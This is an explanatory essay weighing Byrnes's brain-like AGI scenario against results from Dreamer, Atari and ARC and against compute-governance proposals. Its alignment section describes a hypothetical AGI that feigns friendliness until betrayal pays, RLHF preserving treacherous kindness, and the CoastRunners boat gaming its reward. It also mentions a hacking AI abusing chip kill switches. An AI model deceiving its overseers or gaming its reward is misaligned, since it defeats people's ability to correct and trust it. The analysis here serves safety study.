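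DreamerV3's most ambitious test was Minecraft, a game in which players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. The program had to find a diamond, the last of twelve items that begin with a log and include wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in a game. It learned without human examples, and each training run used a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, for nine days. All ten runs found diamonds within 100 million steps. OpenAI's earlier program, VPT, needed recordings of human play and 720 chips for nine days, though its controls were also more difficult.

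At the game's 20 steps per second, 100 million steps amount to 58 days of non-stop play, although the paper puts the figure at about 100 days. Experienced people find a diamond in about 20 minutes, but that is a measure of how well they play and not of how long they took to learn. The developers also made the game easier. Breaking a block normally requires holding down a mouse button for hundreds of steps. A beginner that picked at random among 25 actions would manage 400 such steps in a row with a probability of

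(1/25)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁶⁰

so the developers made blocks break within a few steps. They also let the program craft each tool with a single action. People don't face this problem, because they already know how to use a mouse.

An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a DreamerV3 run took no more than 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need. DreamerV3 shows that a program can learn a difficult skill with little compute. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, but the program learned each domain from scratch, and the paper leaves a single world model for all of them to future research.

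Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, made the Minecraft task harder. Their program, Dreamer 4, used an ordinary mouse and keyboard and never played the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the video.
2. The program learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards.
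3. The actor improved on those actions by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven attempts. It also worked from a fixed list of intermediate goals supplied by the researchers, so it did not have to plan the project itself.

Dreamer 4 uses imitation learning in its second stage and reinforcement learning in its third, which is the order Greenblatt expects developers to use with an early brain-like system. The third stage helped most with the hardest items. This makes Byrnes's objection to imitation less persuasive, though it doesn't prove that the same mixture would work for the brain's algorithm.

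Dreamer 4 also learned a lot from video without recorded actions. When the researchers withheld the players' actions from all but 100 hours of the recordings, the model still predicted the effects of actions about as well as with the full data on one measure of image quality, and reached 85 per cent of the full improvement on another. A person playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as placing blocks or riding a boat. But objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed, and the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, far less than it would need to keep track of a business for a year.

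Training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, although the finished world model runs in real time on one H100. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects researchers to make training efficient early, while the method still seems irrelevant, because nobody would do a year-long training run if a few months of work could shorten it. Training the Dreamer programs went from using one chip to using hundreds while they were still playing games. The later task was harder, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the increase is closer to what Greenblatt would predict.

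### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test measures how much a program can learn from little experience. It allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 per cent corresponds to random play and 100 per cent to the average human player. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that the human players used for the standard learned each game under the same constraints, so the comparison is fairer than it is for Minecraft.

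| System | Score relative to people |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | mean 125%, median 49% |
| DyMoDreamer | mean 157%, median 71% |
| NASDAQ | mean 93% |
| BBF | middle half of scores, mean 84% |
| MeanQ-BBF | middle half of scores, mean 96% |

Very high scores in a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, can raise a program's mean above 100 per cent even if it isn't superhuman in general. DreamerV3's median shows that in about half the games it scored less than half as well as people. In Freeway, where the player earns a point for crossing a road, people score 30 and DreamerV3 scored 0. A random player almost never gets across, so the program has almost no successes to learn from.

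The two BBF results come from Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") learns without using a world model to plan. The team trained five copies of its network together and averaged their estimates of future reward, which raised the score from 84 to 96 per cent but took eight times as much computation. Making one network about five times as large took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 72 per cent. DreamerV3, by contrast, learned better and from less experience as its developers enlarged it from 12 million to 400 million parameters. Extra computation can therefore replace some experience, but only if the algorithm can use it.

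Progress since DreamerV3 (2023) has been uneven, and neither of two results from 2026 looks like a sudden advance. *NASDAQ* presents a new method with a lower mean score than DreamerV3's. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, a program called Wayfarer did about as well as DreamerV3 or better on a set of difficult Atari games, measured by its average score over the whole of training. Training took 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

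Learning as fast as a person would not be a clear sign of a new algorithm, because known methods already come close to that speed in simple games, with no previous knowledge of balls, roads or enemies. But Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that the 26 games need neither advanced exploration nor memory, both of which a person starting a company needs constantly.

### Small puzzle solvers

Some programs described as brain-inspired are much smaller. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network of 27 million parameters, trained on 1,000 examples, that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The network, HRM, has parts that work at different speeds, which its developers compare to the brain's hierarchy of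 processing. They present it as a step towards a general-purpose reasoner and an alternative to the written reasoning of LLMs.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million parameters | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | about 45% | about 8% |
| CompressARC, trained on one puzzle at a time | about 20–34% | about 4% |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then analysed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published on 15 August 2025. It did not consider HRM's score of 2 per cent on the harder puzzles meaningful progress. The analysts compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of similar size and found that the brain-like hierarchy made hardly any difference. Much of the performance came from a loop in which the network repeatedly refined its own answer. Practice on other puzzles helped little, and HRM had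 mostly memorised solutions to the tasks it was evaluated on.

*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes that HRM's gains may come largely from applying the same network repeatedly rather than from its hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model supports this view, because it scores higher than HRM with a single network and no hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model also depends on a label that identifies each puzzle, and its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 falls to zero when the label is blank. These programs are further from general competence than the Dreamer agents, which have to explore a world and act in it.

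CompressARC may be the most interesting of the three for Byrnes's argument. According to ARC Prize, it has no pretraining and no outside data, so it learns everything from the puzzle it is solving. Its scores are modest, but they show that a very small program can extract a rule from a few examples. It is unknown whether anything like this works outside tidy grid puzzles.

### Small groups and large laboratories

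Some of this work fits Byrnes's picture of researchers who publish toy models. The Tiny Recursive Model has one author, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, and won first prize in ARC Prize's paper awards. Feigenbaum and colleagues work at the University of California, Irvine, with some support from public research grants. They lacked the computing power to train BBF at its best setting, so they updated their networks only a quarter as many times per step of play. DreamerV3's code is public, and anyone with one data-centre chip can repeat the Minecraft experiment in nine days.

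Dreamer 4 doesn't fit this scenario. Its developers work at Google DeepMind and used hundreds of TPUs, which few universities could devote to a video game. DeepMind also has its own LLMs. Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, Gemma 3, on the same Minecraft recordings for comparison. It made an iron pickaxe 11 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for Dreamer 4. Researchers at DeepMind who discovered a better learning algorithm could combine it with an LLM straight away.

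If a laboratory like this makes the discovery, it will have enough chips to run Greenblatt's inefficient first version and investors who want products. Outsiders might then see products, or at least a rapid increase in the laboratory's spending on the new method.

A small group could still be the first to build such a system, and the computing power it needs should become easier to afford. A commenter under Byrnes's essay expected the price of a human lifetime's worth of computation to fall from about $200,000 in 2025 to about $30,000 in 2030. A university department could afford several runs at the lower price. The results so far suggest that small groups are good at finding methods that save compute, but moving from a grid or an Atari screen to a rich environment has taken a large company. If the missing algorithm is as efficient as Byrnes believes, that pattern would not hold for general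 AI, because a small group would have enough compute to build it.

### Why there might be almost no warning

Byrnes expects no warning mainly because, in his scenario, the method remains a niche beside LLMs until very late, needs no revenue, and may reach superintelligence before anyone deploys it. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that a brain-like learner keeps learning after a test ends, so it may fail to understand something on Monday and work it out by Friday. To find out what such a system could do, evaluators would have to measure how fast it learns, and that speed might change as it found better ways to study.

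If the developers reveal how their system works, many others can copy it, which Byrnes expects would make the takeoff even faster, but if they keep it secret, outsiders can't assess the risk. He can imagine a group with a long lead deliberately slowing down to run safety tests, though he thinks this would gain months at best. The group would also need excellent secrecy, so outsiders would see no sign of the system even in this most responsible version of the scenario.

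Seth Herd, who commented on a draft of the essay, agrees that an efficient learner could improve rapidly with little warning. But he hopes that such systems will learn badly before they learn well, and that people who watch one improve itself by learning will grasp how serious the situation is. That hope fits Greenblatt's expectation that weaker versions will come first.

In a sense, Herd's hope has already come true, because Dreamer 4 learns badly in public, with videos of its mistakes. But a program that finds a diamond in seven attempts out of a thousand doesn't frighten many people, and there is no obvious reason it should. For the hope to be fully realised, a system would have to learn badly in a way that people recognised from their own lives, as a toddler does when learning to talk.

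If training takes two weeks to cover twenty years of human development, a finished algorithm would pass the level of a three-year-old after about two days. The warning would therefore have to come from unfinished versions that got stuck at that level. Byrnes expects no long plateau once a system can do intellectual work that LLMs can't. But a program that learned to talk like a three-year-old by living in a simulated house would be well below that threshold. A child psychologist would find it astonishing, even though it would earn no money and score below every LLM on every benchmark.

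Byrnes allows that a system would count as impressive if it merely seemed intelligent. If the simulated toddler meets that standard, there might be up to two years of warning by his estimate. The phrase "essentially no warning" in his conclusion therefore fits the short end of his range better than the long end. It also fits the public better than specialists, who could have been reading about the toddler's predecessors for years.

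### Comparing the signs

A warning sign is useful if it appears early enough for people to respond and rarely appears when nothing important has happened. The estimates below are judgements, since there is no record of past arrivals of general AI to check them against.

| Sign | When it would appear | How often it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A small network gets a high score on a reasoning test | Possibly years ahead | Very often |
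| One network learns each new game faster than the last | Possibly years ahead | Fairly often, if the games are similar |
| A system acquires language without training on text | Before it can do useful intellectual work | Seldom, if it can discuss new subjects |
| A system learns an unfamiliar job as fast as a person | Late, perhaps months before superintelligence | Seldom, if outsiders choose the job |
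| A research group suddenly stops publishing | Late, or not at all | Nearly always |

HRM has already caused one alarm of the first kind. Around the beginning of August 2025, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* listed it among several lines of research described as close to human-like continual learning. The post gave about a 75 per cent chance that within six months this research would produce a small model that matched GPT-4 in language and never stopped learning. Replies included an estimate of 10 per cent and the objection that HRM did suspiciously well on certain puzzles but had shown no results in language, mathematics or programming. About two weeks after the post, ARC Prize published an analysis showing that the brain-like part of the design contributed almost nothing to the score.

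The second sign would be a program that learns its twentieth video game faster than its first, as people do. DreamerV3's main weakness is that it starts from nothing in each new domain. If a program improved this way across very different games, without its programmers adjusting it in between, it would have learned something more general than skill at any of them. Observers could also plot how quickly it learned each game and see whether the improvement was speeding up.

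Language is a better warning sign than most, because Byrnes says a system has to use language before it is clearly relevant to AGI. Simple signals between simulated agents wouldn't be enough, since Mordatch and Abbeel's program produced those in 2017. The learner would have to pick up grammar from what it saw and heard, then say something sensible about a subject its developers had not prepared. But developers have little reason to withhold text, and if the learner had read the internet, observers would struggle to tell its conversation from an LLM's.

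Byrnes gave an example of the fourth sign in the discussion under his essay. He wrote that when people who expect LLMs to become AGI want one to run a restaurant, they talk about collecting emails and files from many successful restaurants, or building a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. No human restaurant owner has learned the trade that way. A fair test would give the system only what a new manager gets, and let outsiders choose the business after training had finished. LLMs might pass such a test first, as GPT-6 Astra did with the small games of ARC-AGI-3, so a pass would show that powerful AI was close but not which kind. If Byrnes is right about the remaining work, a pass would also come too late to be much use as a warning.

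Silence is the easiest sign to notice and the hardest to interpret. Suppose that 200 groups are looking for new learning algorithms, and that a tenth of them stop publishing each year because money runs out, people leave or a company buys them. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 15 chance that one group finds the brain's algorithm, and a 50 per cent chance that it then goes quiet. The expected number of meaningful silences is 1/15 × 1/2, or 0.033 a year, compared with 20 ordinary ones:

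0.033 / (20 + 0.033) ≈ 1/600

All these numbers are invented, but the result would have to be very different for silence alone to justify alarm. Knowing what else the group was doing would help. If only one of the 20 ordinary silences each year came from a group that kept hiring, and a successful group always kept hiring, then about one in 30 silences combined with hiring would come from a successful group. But a group that needs only ten chips and thirty person-years may not need to hire anyone. And if a single training run took the system from irrelevance to superintelligence, its developers would have had no reason to go quiet beforehand.

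## What would be left of compute governance

Compute governance tries to influence who can build powerful AI by controlling the chips it needs, through measures such as limits on training, monitoring of data centres and export rules. It could give governments some control over AI even if they missed every warning sign. The approach suits an industry that trains LLMs in enormous data centres, but Byrnes thinks it would achieve very little against a learner that needs ten chips.

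### Why regulators start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control than the other things AI developers need. Large training runs are detectable, because they take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. By one estimate the paper cites, only around 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Chips are excludable, since their owner can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up their speed. Finally, few firms supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia has over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

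The team rated the other inputs in the same way:

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | high | high | high | high |
| Data | low | medium | medium | low |
| Algorithms | low | low | medium | medium |
| Talent | medium | medium | low | medium |

If Byrnes is right, controlling chips would lose most of its value to regulators, and they would have to work with algorithms and talent instead. Ten H100s in their servers draw a little over 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. TSMC and Nvidia would still make the chips, but a buyer of ten is an ordinary customer. Gaming cards are even harder to track. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs.

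Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that deep learning uses far more computation than some other AI methods, so their focus on it biases them towards concluding that compute matters. They also accept that compute governance can't reliably reach the hardware needed for a small model with dangerous abilities, so other policies will have to deal with such models. To protect privacy, they recommend leaving consumer hardware out of any controls. That is sensible for LLMs, but it would also exempt the machines Byrnes has in mind.

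### Legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and must assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

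A training run of 10²² FLOP, roughly what Byrnes expects, is a thousandth of the European threshold and a ten-thousandth of the American ones. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but 10²² FLOP costs about $6,700 at the price used earlier for a human lifetime of learning, so a threshold that low would cover a great many harmless university projects. A group that ignored it and used its own ten chips would leave almost nothing for a regulator to find.

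The EU AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, such as its abilities or its number of users, and this power would remain. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the market, and Byrnes expects that nobody will market a brain-like learner before it is superintelligent.

The thresholds look much better if Greenblatt is right that the first working version will need a thousand times a human lifetime of computation. That is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds all three thresholds. At the pace of efficiency gains Ho and colleagues measured for language models, the method would drop below the American thresholds in about one year, after becoming three times as efficient, and below the European one in a little over three years, after becoming 30 times as efficient. Regulators would therefore learn of the method while only large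 companies could use it, but they would have to act fairly quickly.

### Data centres, exports and pauses

Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence, so he says in *Foom & Doom 1* that it would help only marginally for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run.

Rules that stop almost every group would still fail if enough groups could train a superintelligence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that only five companies can train one, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so recklessly. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5 per cent a year. Now suppose that 20,000 groups can do it, and that the rules stop 99 per cent of them, which would be an excellent result in most areas of policing. If each of the remaining 200 has the same 1 per cent chance, the total chance is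 87 per cent a year.

Monitoring would still have some value after training. A superintelligence that began on ten chips would try to get more, and Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of minds with human ability and speed. Governments that knew where the large clusters were could secure them in advance or shut them down in an emergency. This might limit how many copies the first system could run, if the operators acted before it broke into the clusters. The remote "kill switches" that some people propose for chips could make shutdown easier, but Sastry and colleagues warn that the switches create security risks of their own. A system that was good at hacking might use them to disable their owners' chips.

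Export controls have a similar limit. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2023 it extended the rules to the RTX 4090. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for Chinese customers. The controls can make it harder for a country to assemble 100,000 chips, which affects its LLMs and how many copies of any AI it can run. They can't plausibly keep ten chips from a determined group, since smugglers have moved far more. A country that can't buy large clusters also has a stronger reason to look for algorithms that don't need them.

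A pause on frontier training would not apply to the researchers Byrnes worries about, because they work with toy models. It would delay them only if they depended on better LLMs, for instance if LLM agents were doing the search for a new algorithm. Some people object to pauses because chips would keep accumulating, so a new algorithm could spread faster once found. Byrnes gives this objection little weight because he thinks the world already has more than enough hardware.

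Governments could try to make ordinary computers too weak to be dangerous. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an amateur's attempt to find a safe level, judges a Commodore 64 home computer from the 1980s almost certainly safe but reaches no firm conclusion about a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby computer. Because people can connect many small machines, it proposes setting the legal limit about a thousand times below the dangerous level, ending production of powerful chips and removing the existing ones. The estimates are rough, but they give a fair idea of what a purely hardware-based ban would require, and no government is likely to attempt it.

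### What a larger computer still buys

Even if anyone can train a human-level AI, a company with 100,000 chips can run more copies of it and can probably train a more capable one. Regulators might therefore focus on the largest companies and rely on those companies' AIs to protect everyone from AIs trained by others.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out a version of this argument. They start with the money i that a developer spends on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance p those operations produce:

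p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of pictures with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others reach the spenders' earlier level. Large developers therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before those abilities spread to test the models and prepare defences.

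Their argument depends on that interval, which a sudden jump could remove. Suppose a company spends 10,000 times as much on compute as a small group does, and a dangerous ability requires ten times the company's present effective compute. If efficiency triples every year, the company gets there in about two years and the small group in about ten and a half, which leaves more than eight years to prepare. If a single discovery makes training 100,000 times as efficient, both get there immediately. The company could still train a far more capable system, so the performance effect would remain, but nobody would have had time to use that advantage for defence. If the discovery made training only 1,000 times as efficient, the small group would get there about four years after the company.

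In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues also assume that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements. They later suppose instead that large companies keep their advances secret, which increases those companies' lead. In Byrnes's scenario, the small group might be the one with the secret, and the company's extra chips would then help it little until it learned the method. The company would regain its lead about two weeks after the method leaked, unless the first system had gained a decisive advantage by then.

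Byrnes has a different objection, which would apply even after a gradual spread. He doubts that the large companies and governments would use their better AIs to protect the world from reckless small groups. They might fail to coordinate, attack might be easier than defence, or they might not try. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which the world's many clever people and powerful institutions haven't managed to ban. He adds that an AI able to create a pandemic is still dangerous when a better AI exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues partly agree, saying that a superior model might not easily find a cure for toxic agents. They also accept that overseeing compute may be inadequate if AI above a certain level is uncontrollable no matter who builds it.

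The first human-level AI may not need a large cluster. Byrnes points out that people do many more experiments on small computers than on giant ones. A start-up or university group that found a much better algorithm might try to reach human level with the machines it had before seeking funding for bigger ones. That is plausible if the small machines are enough. If they aren't, the group will have to go to investors or a cloud company, and compute governance will work much as its supporters intend.

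### Rules for companies

A law could regulate companies instead of individual models. California does this only in part. Its revenue test decides which developers have the heaviest duties, but those duties still concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they wouldn't apply to a brain-like learner that a large company trained on ten chips. A rule that covered all of a company's AI research would close this gap. It could also require staff to report unexpectedly capable systems of any size, since they are better placed than anyone monitoring electricity use to notice a toy model learning unusually fast.

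Such a rule could matter a great deal if a laboratory like DeepMind makes the discovery, but it would probably miss an independent group. Thirty person-years at $300,000 each cost $9 million, and ten H100s add roughly $310,000, so a size threshold low enough to cover such a group would also cover thousands of ordinary software firms.

Byrnes says it might also help slightly if governments announced that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, or if they made developers liable for harm, though he has no strong opinion on liability. Liability seems a weak deterrent here, because a group that expects to build a superintelligence may not expect to still exist by the time anyone could sue it.

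### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed attempt to combine limits on chips with limits on research comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its limits are far stricter than anything in force:

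| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | only with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | only in monitored facilities |

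The team chose the chip limit and the two FLOP limits to work together. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with unmonitored chips could therefore easily exceed the lower limit, but exceeding the upper one would be impractical. A limit of 16 chips also exempts nearly all private individuals, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025.

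Byrnes's learner would fit within these limits. Two weeks on ten H100s comes to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so neither the cluster nor the run would need approval, and the list of approved methods would not apply. If the run took 2 × 10²² FLOP, as his comparison with GPT-4 implies, the group would need permission, but its chips would not be monitored, so inspectors could not use them to detect an unapproved run. The draft allows its technical body to lower the cluster limit, perhaps to eight chips. However, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, are unsure how hard it would be to find clusters of 1,000, and think finding clusters of under 100 might be quite difficult.

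They acknowledge this weakness, writing that other paradigms would probably need far less compute than deep learning and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". They therefore define AI broadly, so that researchers can't escape the rules by inventing something that isn't machine learning, and they add restrictions on research.

Two further reasons for those restrictions also apply to LLMs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years the amount of training allowed without approval will achieve what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. Progress can also come in steps, as it did with the transformer, and inspectors might then have little warning that their limits no longer worked. The agreement would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the agreement's verification, while allowing narrow applications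 such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

### Can governments restrict an idea?

Scher and colleagues consider such a ban enforceable partly because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, can contribute to frontier AI research. That may be a fair count of the people who can improve LLMs, but those who might discover how the cortex learns also include neuroscientists, mathematicians and hobbyists with a gaming PC, and nobody has a list of them. Sanctions against a country would do little to stop a dozen people working without their government's knowledge.

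A research ban would also be hard to define. A study of how dopamine changes connections in the striatum could help people with Parkinson's disease, but it could also supply a missing part of the algorithm. The same is true of maps of the mouse cortex. A ban limited to machine learning would miss much of the relevant work, while extending it to neuroscience would obstruct medicine. Byrnes's own research on making brain-like AI safe might be illegal. Even with a ban, the tens of thousands of neuroscience papers already published would remain available.

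Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they want them to be as narrow as possible. They cite secrecy about nuclear weapons as a precedent. But the draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change which research is forbidden, for up to thirty days, if delay would be a security risk. Such speed might be necessary after a breakthrough, but it could also make a scientist's subject illegal overnight. They respond to the charge that their plan would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument has some force, but it doesn't show that the governments holding these powers could be trusted with them.

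The record of attempts to keep ideas secret is discouraging. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had put together largely from public sources. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Few countries have hydrogen bombs even so, because building one also requires rare materials and large factories, whereas someone who understood a brain-like learning algorithm would need only a computer to use it.

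Byrnes considers restrictions on toy-model research so unlikely that he calls discussing them a waste of time. He may be too dismissive of voluntary measures, since a journal or research funder can ask authors to hold back a dangerous result without a treaty. But this would work only if people recognised the result as dangerous, and in his scenario almost nobody does until very late.

### Secrecy and a spent lead

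If a group did recognise what it had, it could keep the method secret and use its lead for testing, though Byrnes thinks this would gain a few months at best. Large AI companies already publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. A discovery inside such a company might therefore stay secret at first for commercial reasons.

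A simple algorithm is unusually hard to keep secret, however. An employee could explain its main idea in one conversation, whereas stealing a finished LLM requires copying an enormous file. Suppose that each person who knows the algorithm has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any month. The chance of keeping it secret for six months would be 74 per cent if five people knew it, and 16 per cent if thirty did. Good testing needs outsiders, so using the delay to test the algorithm would make a leak more likely. The group also couldn't prevent other researchers from discovering the algorithm independently.

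A government could help by giving the group protected facilities and a small number of cleared testers, and by asking other groups that came close to hold back. But it would first have to know that the group existed and have its trust. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments set up channels for leading companies to share information about dangerous abilities. Extending these channels to small laboratories and universities would cost little, and a researcher with an alarming result would at least know whom to call. On Byrnes's estimate, the call might come only weeks before superintelligence, but such channels are one of the few measures that would work equally well for systems using ten chips or 100,000.

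### Campaigns against language models

Byrnes fears that some efforts to delay AGI may bring it closer. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that public campaigns concentrate on LLMs, so researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He says almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes most of them sincerely see their work this way and will persuade regulators to see it the same way.

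He gives several examples of the language but no evidence that a campaign has brought such researchers money, recruits or lighter regulation. They could also be using it simply because LLMs are unreliable and hard to interpret, which anyone selling an alternative would mention. The rules that campaigners ask for may have a more direct effect. Sastry and colleagues note that extra scrutiny of large training runs could encourage research into more efficient algorithms, though they think companies already have very strong reasons to pursue it. A strict cap would strengthen those reasons, because a laboratory that could no longer train larger LLMs would have thousands of talented people looking for another approach.

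How far the criticism applies depends on what a campaign asks for. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That demand covers any method, as does MIRI's draft, which forbids developing superintelligence "by any means". The calls of 2026 focused more on the largest companies. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. If "the frontier" means the largest LLMs, a slower pace would not restrict Byrnes's researchers and might lead others to join them. But evaluators inside a company could also examine its small experiments if the agreement gave them access to all its research.

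Byrnes doesn't offer a better campaign. He imagines advocates replying that people warned about AGI in general terms for decades and nobody listened until they could point to chatbots. His answer is "sigh, I dunno". He still favours telling people about the risks of AI that isn't an LLM. He expects this to delay AGI only slightly, but thinks it would bring more people into safety research.

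## What alignment would involve

If rules can't stop somebody from building a brain-like learner, much depends on the reward function its builders choose. Byrnes uses "technical alignment" to mean the problem of finding the code, training and tests that will give an AI a particular aim. People disagree about what that aim should be, but he focuses on a much lower standard, an AGI that isn't waiting for a chance to kill its programmers and users. In *Foom & Doom 2* he predicts that a brain-like AGI would fail even this standard unless researchers come up with new ideas. It would pursue its goals without caring whether people lived or died, and it would act friendly for as long as that was useful.

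### The man in the ice-cream queue

Byrnes imagines an observer who has no social instincts and sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed gets an ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. This gives the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people would also react in other ways, such as feeling sorry for Ahmed because he looks sad, or avoiding the queue because they think only losers stand in it. Their social instincts make them want to do, or avoid doing, some of the things they see other people do.

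A brain-like learner would resemble the observer without instincts, unless its programmers gave it an equivalent of those instincts. It could observe a million kind acts and learn to predict who helps whom and how the recipient feels, but these predictions would not make it want to help. Understanding other people's minds would not make it want to help either. Byrnes notes that hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. The learner would probably be kind whenever kindness brought it reward, but Byrnes rejects the assumption that an agent which gains from cooperating in 95 per cent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent.

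LLMs get much of their behaviour by imitating text, and people who write kindly are rarely planning to betray their readers. Byrnes therefore thinks that kind behaviour from an LLM was roughly as good a sign of lasting kindness as it is from a person, at least before developers began training heavily on checkable tasks. He divides an LLM's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and everything else, such as rude or incoherent answers. Training on human feedback removes the rude and incoherent answers, but it can't distinguish lasting kindness from the treacherous kind. If pretraining produced the three in proportions of 45%, 5% and 50%, to use invented numbers, training on human feedback would leave 90% lasting and 10% treacherous kindness, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Byrnes expects training on checkable tasks to increase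 the treacherous share, because it rewards success however the model achieves it.

He compares this to an exchange rate at which developers trade trustworthiness for competence. Better training tasks could reduce the loss of trustworthiness, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it. A brain-like learner would be worse off because it would start without any kindness learned from imitation.

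Greenblatt replied in the essay's comments that methods developed for LLMs, including human feedback and interpretability (finding out what a network's internal activity represents), should carry over to systems like MuZero. Byrnes answers that human feedback only adjusts a model that is already competent. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's behaviour. Without it, intensive training on a learned model of human preferences can produce nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" repeated, which is useless but harmless. A brain-like learner would need intensive training on reward to become competent, so if it found a flaw in the same preference model, it would exploit the flaw competently. Interpretability seems more likely to carry over, and Byrnes's proposals depend on it.

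### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The programmers rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, and expected it to finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered its boat in circles there. The boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the program still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Researchers call it specification gaming when a program scores well on the reward function its programmers wrote without doing what they intended.

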